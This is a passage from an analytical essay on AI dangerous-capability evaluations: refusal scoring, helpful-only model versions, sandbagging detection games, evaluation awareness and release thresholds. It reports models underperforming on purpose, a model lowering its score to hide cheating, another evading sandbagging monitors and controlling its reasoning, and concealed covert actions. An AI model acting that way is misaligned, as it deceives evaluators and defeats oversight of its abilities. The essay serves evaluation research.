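| Error from counting refusals as wrong | 10 points too low | 30 too low | 36 too low |
| Error from dropping refused questions | 20 points too high | None | 6 too low |

If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions, gets a share *a* of the answered ones right and would get a share *b* of the refused ones right, its score with no refusals would be (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*. Counting refusals as wrong sets *b* to zero. Leaving them out assumes that *b* equals *a*, which gives an error of *r*(*a* − *b*).

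The usual direction of that error is unclear. Developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests, and those may need the most specialised knowledge. But a model may also refuse an easy textbook question because it names an alarming pathogen.

On a 60-question test of unwritten laboratory know-how, OpenAI sometimes reports an additional score that counts refusals as right answers, along with "safe completions", which leave out the dangerous part. This adjustment can move a model across OpenAI's warning line, an expert baseline of 80 per cent. In the GPT-5.6 system card, which reports OpenAI's own tests and summarises those of outsiders, GPT-5.4 scored 65 per cent without the adjustment and 83.8 per cent with it. The gap implies that the model refused or sidestepped nearly a fifth of the questions. Excluding those questions would give a score of about 80 per cent, and the earlier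 GPT-5.5 card says that GPT-5.4 fell short of the baseline when OpenAI excluded refusals.

The lowest and highest figures are easy to publish, and they let readers see how much the refusals could matter. But the range is as wide as the refusal rate, so readers learn almost nothing from it about a model that refuses 90 per cent of a test. Readers also can't assume that two developers scored a test in the same way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports against the STREAM reporting standard and found that the reports sometimes describe the same test differently.

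### Where refusals blocked a conclusion about GPT-5.5

SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when the filters were off but the model could still refuse, shows both how little refusals can matter and how much. SecureBio ran its question sets on the later of its two pre-release versions:

| Question set | GPT-5.5's score | GPT-5.5's refusals | Heavy refusals by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
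| Virology | 52.0% | None | |
| Molecular biology | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4: over half |
| Human pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4: over 90%; GPT-5.4: 35% |
| World Class Biology | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4: about 16% each |

This problem probably has little effect on GPT-5.5's own scores. The model refused no questions on the virology test, so it lost marks only for wrong answers. Better elicitation might still have raised its score, but counting refusals differently could not have.

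Unanswered questions make it harder to compare GPT-5.5 with other models. Only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the human-pathogen questions when unanswered ones are excluded. Opus 4 answered fewer than one in ten, too few to rank it. GPT-5.4 answered 65 per cent. If it got, say, 66 per cent of those right, it could have scored from 43 to 78 per cent had it answered every question. GPT-5.5's score of 64.7 per cent is well inside that range.

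On World Class Biology, the ranking of the models depends on whether refusals count as wrong answers. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2 per cent on the questions it answered, which is higher than GPT-5.5. If its refusals count as wrong, its score drops to about 48 per cent, below GPT-5.5. The same change lowers GPT-5.2 Pro from 63.2 to about 53 per cent, level with GPT-5.5. A fairer comparison of two models would use only the questions that both answered. SecureBio's charts mark models that refuse more than a quarter of a test, which at least warns readers not to trust the ranking.

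Filters also prevented a fair comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts on BioTIER, a test of what models should decline, but GPT-5.4's figure included the effect of its filters. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts after release.

Refusals limited the results most on the agent tasks. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23 per cent of its attempts to get DNA designs past suppliers' checks, and it refused often on most of the nine protein-design tasks. SecureBio ran at least 20 attempts at each protein task, twice as many as for other models, but still had too few attempts without a refusal to conclude much. Every attempt at the planning task contained a refusal. That task was one of only three protein tasks with an expert baseline, so SecureBio also lost one of its three comparisons with people on these tasks.

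The model answered nearly all the exam questions but more often refused the tasks that most resemble an attacker's work. A near-zero refusal rate on question sets therefore doesn't mean the rate will be as low on agent tasks.

### Refusals that contain answers

Some of GPT-5.5's responses were worded as refusals but still helped with the task. On one protein-design task, it declined to recommend a tool for the harmful purpose, then listed several suitable tools, including correct answers. On another, it refused and then kept working, sometimes until it finished. On the planning task, it refused, then searched the web and offered an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original one.

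The scores also show that a refusal didn't always end the attempt. If it had, a model's average score couldn't have been higher than the share of attempts without a refusal. On at least three of the protein-design tasks, the average was higher than that share, because the model had earned marks in attempts that began with a refusal.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a refusal as a response that gives the user no information. But many of GPT-5.5's refusals do give some information. A program that detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will give these responses zero in an ability test, even when they solve part of the task, which makes the model look less capable than it is. The same program will count them as successes for the safeguards in a safeguards test, so the model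 also looks safer than it is.

SecureBio scores refusals inconsistently. Its scores for the DNA tasks count refusals as zero, although it says that the model typically submitted a partly correct answer even when it refused the supplier-check task. For the protein tasks, its raw scores include the marks earned by attempts that contained a refusal, while its corrected scores exclude those attempts. I think the best fix is to record whether each answer contains a refusal and, separately, how much of the task it solves, ignoring the refusal.

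The same problem arose in the expert conversations, where it is harder to score. The models withheld laboratory protocols but supplied search terms for finding existing ones. SecureBio thinks that withholding practical detail probably limits how much the models help novices, but that the high-level guidance might still be useful to experienced people. In some cases, giving a harmless-sounding reason for the request weakened a refusal.

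### What a helpful-only version adds

With a helpful-only version of GPT-5.5, SecureBio could have scored all nine protein tasks and compared the model's planning score with the experts'. Its interviewers could also have continued questioning the model in the fields where it kept refusing.

OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch candidate outperformed every other model on each protein task it attempted, but it still refused the highest-level planning and the supplier-check task, on which the helpful-only version set the record. Testing only the launch candidate would therefore have left gaps in much the same places as testing GPT-5.5.

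The weakness of a helpful-only version is that it won't be released. Bowen and colleagues point out that a developer may train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so no earlier version without refusals exists and the developer has to build one specially. The extra training could damage or improve other abilities, and the score would then be for a slightly different model than the one released.

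Testers can check whether training a model not to refuse has changed its ability by giving the versions with and without that training harmless tasks that neither refuses. SecureBio reports that the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82 per cent of the original tools' performance when rebuilding published AI tools for biology from their papers, and OpenAI's card gives 85 per cent for the helpful-only version. The scores are reassuringly close, but one task is a limited check. Bowen and colleagues also trained open Llama 3 models not to refuse, and found that accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions held up while refusals fell sharply.

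A test version of a model may also refuse more often than its name suggests. Bowen and colleagues complain that Anthropic called its test versions "low-refusal" without saying how often they refused, and that Meta described its cyber tests as "without guardrails" even though the models kept refusing. OpenAI described some of the versions it supplied in 2026 as having "reduced refusals", which also doesn't tell readers how often they refused. Developers could fix this by publishing the refusal rate on each test.

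Like AISI's cyber scores with the filters off, a helpful-only score also says little about what an ordinary customer can get from the product.

### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI want developers to report both what a model can do and whether it refuses, because each result affects how to interpret the other. If a model can't do anything dangerous even without safeguards, weak refusals are mainly a concern for its successors. If it can but reliably refuses, the developer may be able to sell access to it, as long as the developer protects the weights and is careful about offering fine-tuning. A model that can do dangerous things and doesn't reliably refuse needs stronger safeguards before any release.

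Researchers measured knowledge and willingness separately in four models from 2024. They estimated knowledge with the WMDP chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. To test willingness, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, answering 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10 to 15 per cent. Thirty-nine requests is a small sample, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

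The example supports reporting both measures, since either alone would have missed something about GPT-4o or o1. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because the result depends largely on the chosen threshold. Bowen and colleagues first suppose that 60 per cent accuracy is unacceptable, which makes GPT-4o unfit for release, and then that anything up to 80 per cent is acceptable, which clears all four models. They say that these aren't definitive safety assessments.

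Bowen and colleagues argue that test results should help people plan for later models and for safeguards that fail, as well as support the case that the current model is safe. For that case alone, it might be enough to show either that the model can't do the harmful thing or that it reliably won't. I find their argument convincing for closed models, whose developers can change both the model and its filters after release. The extra testing does add a risk, because building a version without refusals creates a more dangerous model that the developer then has to protect.

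When they surveyed the field in early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that outside testers worked mainly with models whose safeguards were on. They wanted the law to require developers to give government testers the other kind as well. By 2026 OpenAI was supplying versions with fewer refusals to several outside groups:

| Model | Outside tester | Version supplied, besides the launch version or a near equivalent | Subject |
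|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI | Reduced refusals | Biology and cyber |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Reduced refusals | Cyber |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Helpful-only ("railfree") | Biology |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Helpful-only ("railfree") | Software tasks |

For GPT-5.5, the American government's testers at CAISI had a reduced-refusal version for biology, while OpenAI says only that SecureBio had access with the filters off. CAISI's cyber specialists worked with launch versions and switched to the reduced-refusal version when the model refused. This is a sensible use of a short test, but the result doesn't measure either version alone. METR (2026) also received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw written reasoning, which helps to tell refusals from failures. None of these four arrangements covered chemistry.

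Anthropic makes such versions for its own use. It used one to test whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, and judged that an "unsafeguarded" Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. This doesn't show that outsiders had the same access. SecureBio has committed to saying publicly when its access was too limited to judge a model properly.

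### Measuring what refusals hide

Testers could find out how much refusals distort scores by running the launch version and the helpful-only version of several models on the same questions, with the same tools and token budget. They would first check that the two versions do equally well on harmless questions. Then they would split the questions on dangerous subjects into those the launch version answered and those it refused, and compare the helpful-only version's accuracy on the two groups. With 400 answered questions and 200 refused ones, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about eight or nine percentage points.

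If the helpful-only version did equally well on both groups of questions for most models, testers could justifiably drop refused questions, and many older scores would become usable. If it did worse on the refused questions by a consistent amount, testers could correct for that. If the difference varied between models, no scoring rule would work, and testers would need a helpful-only version of every model that refuses a lot. SecureBio has already tested both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and could publish the totals for each group without revealing any questions.

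Agent tasks need a different comparison. Specialists could take the attempts in which the launch version refused, remove the refusal statements, and grade the remaining work alongside the helpful-only version's. If the refused attempts scored nearly as high, careful grading could reveal most of the ability that refusals hide, but the refusals would also protect the public very little.

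## Can a model hide an ability from an outside tester?

Testers can usually find some sign of a refusal in the transcript. But if a model gives a wrong answer when it could have given the right one, the transcript may look the same as if the model lacked the ability.

Suppose three models each score 30 per cent on a virology test but could have scored 50 per cent. The first inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions and deliberately answered questions wrong. Someone, perhaps a developer who wants to avoid a capability threshold, trained the second to do badly on such tests. The third recognised a safety test and answered more cautiously, leaving out details, but did not aim for a low score. "Sandbagging" covers the first two cases but not the third. Recognising a test, known as evaluation awareness, does not necessarily lower a model's score.

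### Underperforming on purpose

There is some evidence, though thin, that models have hidden abilities without being told to. Apollo Research lists strategic underperformance on capability tests, known as sandbagging, among the deceptive behaviours it has seen in models from around 2024. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), points out that such behaviour appeared in scenarios designed to elicit it, so it shows what models can do more than what they usually do. The research institute IAPS goes further in *Evaluation Awareness*, writing that growing evidence shows sandbagging already occurs.

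In the reported case closest to these tests, GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, occasionally did badly on purpose on tests such as biology trivia, without being told to, according to the newsletter article *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 System Cards*. The article suggests that the model had read enough about AI safety tests to "behave well" when it recognised one. It gives no rate, so the effect on a biology score could be anything from trivial to serious.

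Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview was holding back in tests. *Sandbagging*, an online summary of the findings, reports that another Claude model graded 1,000 test transcripts for such signs. Of these, 597 came from a helpful-only version working on biology, and the grader flagged none of them. If the grader would have caught every case, the rate of holding back in biology is below about 0.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

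The grader flagged 20 of the other 403 transcripts, all on AI research tasks, and Anthropic's researchers classed one as possible sandbagging. In that transcript, the model had found the answers to a task and could have submitted a nearly perfect result, but it chose a worse one because perfection would look suspicious. It lowered its own score to influence whoever read it, although it was hiding its cheating rather than its ability.

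### Underperforming on request

There is much stronger evidence that models can hold back when told to. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on tests without getting caught, and Astra evaded even monitors designed to detect sandbagging. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI gave models ordinary questions along with an odd rule for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When asked to think about something other than the question, Astra described a sunlit desk in its reasoning and then answered correctly. For a tester trying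 to find out why a model failed, Astra's written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than GPT-5.5's.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. Astra should therefore still leave traces of its reasoning when it carries out a long cyber intrusion or plans a difficult experiment, but it may leave none on a multiple-choice question that it can answer without reasoning. These results don't show that Astra has ever held back on a dangerous-capability test of its own accord.

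### A game with known answers

Detection methods are hard to assess on real models because nobody knows which ones are hiding something. Researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic avoided this problem in December 2025 by preparing the models themselves. Taylor and colleagues describe a game in which a red team made five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests unless a hidden cue was present. The cue let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, hid no abilities, although two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

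A blue team then had to say which models were hiding an ability and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hard science questions, hacking puzzles and noughts and crosses. Cedar underperformed on nearly all the tests it took, and Oak only on the hacking puzzles. Unlike most outside testers, the blue team had the weights of all five models. In the first phase it could read transcripts, change prompts and examine internal states, but couldn't train the models. It had 160 person-hours, about a working week for four people.

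It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was hiding an ability. It was right about Oak partly by luck, because it was more suspicious of Oak's score on a reasoning test, where Oak was not hiding anything, than of Oak's score on the hacking puzzles.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It now caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but wrongly cleared Oak, and finished with two right out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

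| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Outputs | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, and raised false alarms on honest models |
| Changing the prompt | Inputs and outputs | Raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's |
| Probing internal states for deception | Internal states | Pointed to Cedar but not Oak, with false alarms |
| Adding random noise to the weights* | Control of the weights | Small and inconsistent gains |
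| Training the model not to refuse | Fine-tuning | No gain on any model |
| Training on a different test | Fine-tuning | Restored much of Cedar's performance but not Oak's |
| Training on one correct demonstration from the same test | Fine-tuning | Restored full performance in Cedar and Oak*, and sometimes raised honest models' scores |

\* The researchers tried the noise method, and the single demonstration on Oak's hacking puzzles, only after the game, when they knew the answers.

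### Why reading the outputs failed

The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's wrong answers, which looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes. But it did suspect models that were not hiding any ability. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts noted a score of 49.9 per cent and suggested that the model had aimed for a middling result to avoid attention. Yew was a small model padded to look bigger, so the blue team expected more from it and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

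Of the methods the team tried, prompting was the most misleading. The team tried 16 extra instructions on each model, including Bible verses, expecting a hidden ability to show up as an unusually large gain in performance. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes gained as much from irrelevant text, and different models responded to different prompts. The team could not run enough repeats to tell whether these gains were due to chance. Asking the models to admit to sandbagging didn't work either.

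The blue team had done better in a practice round, when the red team made little effort to fool anyone. The blue team caught one of the two underperforming models from its transcripts, suspected the other and raised no false alarms. Output-only methods may therefore catch a model that hides an ability clumsily, which could include many real cases, but they can't rule out that a model is hiding one carefully.

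Other researchers have looked for signs of a hidden ability in the pattern of a model's answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that psychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who gets only ten of 100 four-option questions right has almost certainly recognised the correct answers and avoided them, because guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand tests.

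The small models in the study didn't do this. When researchers told them to underperform, they favoured certain positions in the list of options, whatever answers appeared there. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) follows this up and reports that Llama-3-8B put about 58 per cent of its answers on just two options. A tester could easily spot that pattern, but a model that spread its answers and scored above chance would pass both a check for favoured positions and a check for below-chance scores.

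### What training and internal access add

Training on one demonstration was the most effective method in the game. The blue team took a transcript of a stronger model solving one task from a test, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and ran the test again. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its hidden cue. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles, but when the researchers did so afterwards, Oak gained 35 points.

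That gain overstates what Oak was hiding, because the cue raised its score by only 13 points. Honest models improved too, with Baobab gaining ten points on the science questions. Most models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the demonstration. The team also kept whichever version of each trained model scored best on the test, which tends to inflate the gains of both honest and dishonest models.

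A tester can therefore use this method to find out what a model can do, but not to prove that it was hiding anything. Finding out what the model can do is more urgent for decisions about dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detecting concealment still matters, because a model that hides an ability may deceive people in other ways.

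The method requires fine-tuning the model but not having its weights, so a developer's hosted fine-tuning service could be enough if it accepted the demonstration. A demonstration is easy to supply for a question with a known answer, but much harder for a whole network intrusion or an open-ended research plan. It also has to come from the kind of test on which the model hides its ability. Oak hid its ability only on hacking puzzles, and the blue team wrongly cleared it because training it on reasoning and programming tasks didn't reveal that.

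The failure of training against refusals to recover hidden abilities matters especially to outside testers, because a helpful-only version is often the deepest access they get. Some earlier studies did recover hidden abilities this way, but Taylor and colleagues say those studies often used training examples much closer to the test. Testers can't assume that a helpful-only version, which doesn't openly refuse, is also free of hidden underperformance.

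Looking inside the models gave mixed results. The blue team trained simple programs, called probes, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones using a model's internal states. Cedar's readings were high on test after test, a more consistent pattern than any other model showed. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the team couldn't correct for that. It didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, though doing so would have led to somewhat better verdicts. The probes failed on Oak, and analysis after the game found no sign that their deception readings rose when Oak was underperforming.

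Hidden abilities could be easier or harder to detect in practice than in this game. The red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform, so neither model had to reason about when to hold back. A model that decided this for itself might reveal it in its written reasoning, although Astra's control over its reasoning makes that sign less reliable. The training that worked on Cedar might also fail on such a model, for instance if it performed well only when it thought it was being trained. The rules also barred the blue team from comparing a model with the one it came from, which a real developer could do. The main game had only five models and one blue team, so the results can't provide a detection rate for any method.

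### How often models notice a test

A model can selectively hold back on a dangerous-capability test only if it recognises the test, or at least its subject. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that it mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. In OpenAI's simulations of its employees' ordinary coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6 per cent of cases, so the rate depends heavily on the context.

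These figures cover only what a model writes down. In Anthropic's checks of Mythos Preview, the rate of signs that the model did not write down was 6.5 per cent, about eight times the rate of those it did. Apollo Research also cites a newer Anthropic method that turns internal states into text, which found unwritten signs 16 per cent of the time.

Even a tester with access to a model's internal states has to decide which measurement to rely on. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found that a probe could tell test prompts from ordinary conversation fairly well in each. But the models were hardly more likely to mention a test when the probe rated a prompt as more test-like. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a probe pointing in a random direction predicted these mentions just as well.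 *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found only one statistically significant correlation among 15, roughly what chance would produce. A single figure for a model's awareness of being tested may therefore depend more on the method than on the model.

The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and counted covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that the model conceals. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in another set of runs, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the results show that these passages affected o3's behaviour.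 A tester who observed o3 without editing its reasoning would have seen only about half as many covert actions as occurred with the passages removed.

### Does noticing a test lower ability scores?

The o3 figures concern misbehaviour, and the Mythos Preview figures concern only whether the model recognises a test, so neither shows that a model hides what it can do. A model that suspects it is being tested might equally try harder. AISI found models cheating in its cyber tests, which suggests that, if anything, they were trying too hard to succeed. This offers little reassurance about biology, where developers train models to be more cautious.

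*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) distinguishes between a model suspecting a test of its abilities and suspecting a test of its safety. Zhuang and Aranguri ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often made the model suspect a test. The model refused 34.7 per cent of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6 per cent when it thought someone was testing its abilities, and 79.8 per cent when it thought someone was testing its safety.

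Some requests arouse more suspicion and also deserve more refusals, so suspicion doesn't explain all of these differences. The gap narrows when every request gets equal weight. The refusal rate is then 38.8 per cent when the model suspects no test, 48.7 per cent when it suspects an ability test and 73.6 per cent when it suspects a safety test. If closed models behave similarly, they will more often refuse biology questions that look like safety tests, and so score lower on them. But a tester can see most refusals, and a helpful-only version of the model avoids most of them. The study doesn't show that the model gave worse answers when it did answer.

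Awareness of being tested could also lower a model's score without the model deliberately hiding an ability. On one set of difficult hacking tasks, Astra often raised the possibility that the task was deliberately impossible. A model that reaches that conclusion might stop early and fail a task it could have completed. OpenAI doesn't report whether this happened.

No published experiment seems to have suppressed a current model's awareness of a test and then measured its skill in biology, chemistry or hacking. Anthropic has suppressed the related internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but Apollo Research reports the effect on misbehaviour, which increased somewhat. Repeating this with ability tests would be informative if scores rose. If they stayed flat or fell, the reason might be that the intervention had damaged the model, since Heidari and colleagues found that strong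 interventions of this kind made Qwen3-32B return empty answers.

### The same task under two labels

A tester can look for signs that a model is hiding an ability without seeing inside it. *Playing Dumb* proposes asking each biosecurity question twice, once in the style of an exam and once casually. A difference in how well the model answers would be suspicious, but rewording the question could also make it easier or harder.

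*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which the model gets a harmless task either on its own or with a note saying that the task is part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The task is the same in both cases, so the score without the note shows what the model can do. The researchers also train the model on invented documents that support the note's claim, because a model that doesn't treat the claim as true has no reason to respond to it. They give the model a motive to score low, so the study tests whether the method can expose a model known to have such a motive.

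To learn about current models as they are, testers would leave out the motive and use helpful-only versions, so that refusals didn't distort the result. If the note changed the outcome on a fifth of the tasks, whether from success to failure or the reverse, testers would need about 850 tasks to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drop of five percentage points in the success rate.

Real weapons questions need a different comparison, because a model can recognize them from their subject with or without a note. Testers could train one copy of the model on a correct answer to a dangerous question and another copy on a correct answer to an equally hard harmless one. A model that isn't hiding anything also improves with such training, so the sign of hiding would be a larger improvement on the dangerous questions than on the harmless ones.

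If leading models from several developers scored the same with and without the note, and training raised their scores on dangerous questions no more than on harmless ones, testers could keep trusting output-only tests to measure ability in those models. If a model repeatedly scored lower with the note, or training raised its scores more on the dangerous questions, a low score on an output-only test would no longer be good evidence that it lacked the ability.

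## What decisions a test result can support

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even if the tests may have missed something. Showing that a model lacks an ability ("ruling it out") is much harder than showing that the model has it ("ruling it in"). For their best models, developers have largely moved from saying "the model cannot do this" to saying "we cannot rule out that it can".

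### Ruling in and ruling out

If a model takes over a simulated network without cheating, the test shows that it can do so at least with the tools and defences provided. A failure proves much less, because a better prompt or another attempt might have worked. It only makes it less likely that the model has the ability, and the more often the test misses that ability in models that have it, the weaker this evidence is.

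Suppose a model has the ability being tested with probability *p*. If the model has it, the test misses it with probability *m*, and the test never gives a false positive. If the test doesn't find the ability, the probability that the model has it is *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

| Chance before the test | After a clean result, if the test misses half | After a clean result, if the test misses a tenth |
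|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 70% | 54% | 19% |

A clean result is therefore much less reassuring for a leading model than for a weak one, because the leading model probably starts near the bottom of the table. Nobody knows the miss rate of the real tests, and repeating a test with the same flaw doesn't reduce that rate.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard, gives an invented example of a developer that sets a threshold in advance. A score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because science students score 60 per cent and the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60 per cent or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill. Easy tests like this can rule out an ability but can't establish that a model has it, and they stop being useful once every leading model passes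 them.

Developers can't rule out that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they can't confirm it either, because nobody can let a model help make one to see whether it works. They can confirm that a model has dangerous hacking abilities, because a working attack on real software demonstrates them directly.

### OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it reasoned that its earlier models were already close to that level and that a series of small improvements could bring a model to it, even if none looked important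 on its own.

The test results were mixed:

| Test | Who wrote the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | SecureBio | No better than earlier models, all of which beat the average human baseline of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty protocols | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | Best model so far, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | Above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
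| Ten World Class Biology questions | SecureBio | Four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |

Outsiders wrote test questions and also assessed the model. Eight SecureBio staff tried a helpful-only version through the ChatGPT website. Partway through, the agent began answering after a single short step, and it scored below o3 on some of the questions. Those low scores are therefore weak evidence of the model's ability. Experts from Signature Science, a national security contractor, found that the model gave no significant help with designing new biological threats. Seven other specialists thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI summarised these findings in its own system card and made the decision itself.

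The ailabwatch post *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the model performed similarly to older ones such as o3, which OpenAI had kept below "High", so the scores alone don't explain why OpenAI treated it as "High". Fortune (2025) quotes a public post by an OpenAI staff member, who called it "deeply irresponsible" to release such a model without comprehensive safeguards, even though the company wasn't certain it was dangerous. OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-5. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the company for acting without definitive evidence and recommends the approach to other developers.

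### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and some safety organisations test the model.

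On 1 September OpenAI replaced this with a positive finding. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI first cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Astra might have read about those flaws in training, so the company built a second set from 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that it can't have memorised, because nobody had reported them. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both from flaws it had discovered.

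This is much stronger evidence than anything in the ChatGPT agent card, because it shows the model doing what the threshold describes. That is enough to conclude that the model has the ability for those targets. OpenAI used its own tests to judge whether those targets amount to "many" critical systems, and the announcement names no outsider who checked those tests. Irregular's separate tests, in which Astra exploited real software but not fully hardened targets, support part of the finding.

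The finding delayed Astra's release but didn't stop it, because OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that those safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous, the decision to release it depends on whether the safeguards hold, and testers face the same asymmetry. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, but that doesn't show how it would respond to an untried jailbreak. On 9 September, OpenAI added a similar warning about its tests of the model's behaviour to Astra's system card, saying that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

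### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the first of its two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1, but not the second, CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about the earlier Opus 5. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns whether a model could replace the very rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design a new weapon.

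The first half of the finding is partly precautionary. Anthropic "treats" Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities, and it judged only that Mythos Preview had "likely" reached that threshold. *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card from the same site, says the model had become too capable for many of the concrete tests. It also reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less weight on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk.

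A claim that a model lacks an ability is harder to support than a claim that it has one. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for one such claim, about Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had run the evaluations, some automated and some involving people, and the decision relied heavily on the latter. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA design task from May 2026. An outside review of public evidence can find gaps in the argument, but not mistakes in tests the reviewers didn't run.

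Anthropic also relies on comparisons between its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't go beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. Such comparisons are a sensible way to save effort, but if the company has misjudged its strongest model, it may repeat the mistake with weaker ones. Anthropic said its CB-2 judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

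The wording of the CB-2 threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that it used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new version appears harder to meet, so readers comparing findings from before and after the change need to know which wording applied.

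gentic.news argues that thresholds like these favour inaction. Nobody can ethically test the whole route to a weapon, so some evidence is always missing, and a developer can cite the gap as a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the line. The article suggests intermediate warning levels, at which a developer would need evidence of safety to avoid adding protections. That would help only if the developer set the levels before seeing the scores.

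### A rule set in advance

Gupta and colleagues designed their trial around a fixed decision rule, which they call threshold exceedance criteria. The method has six steps:

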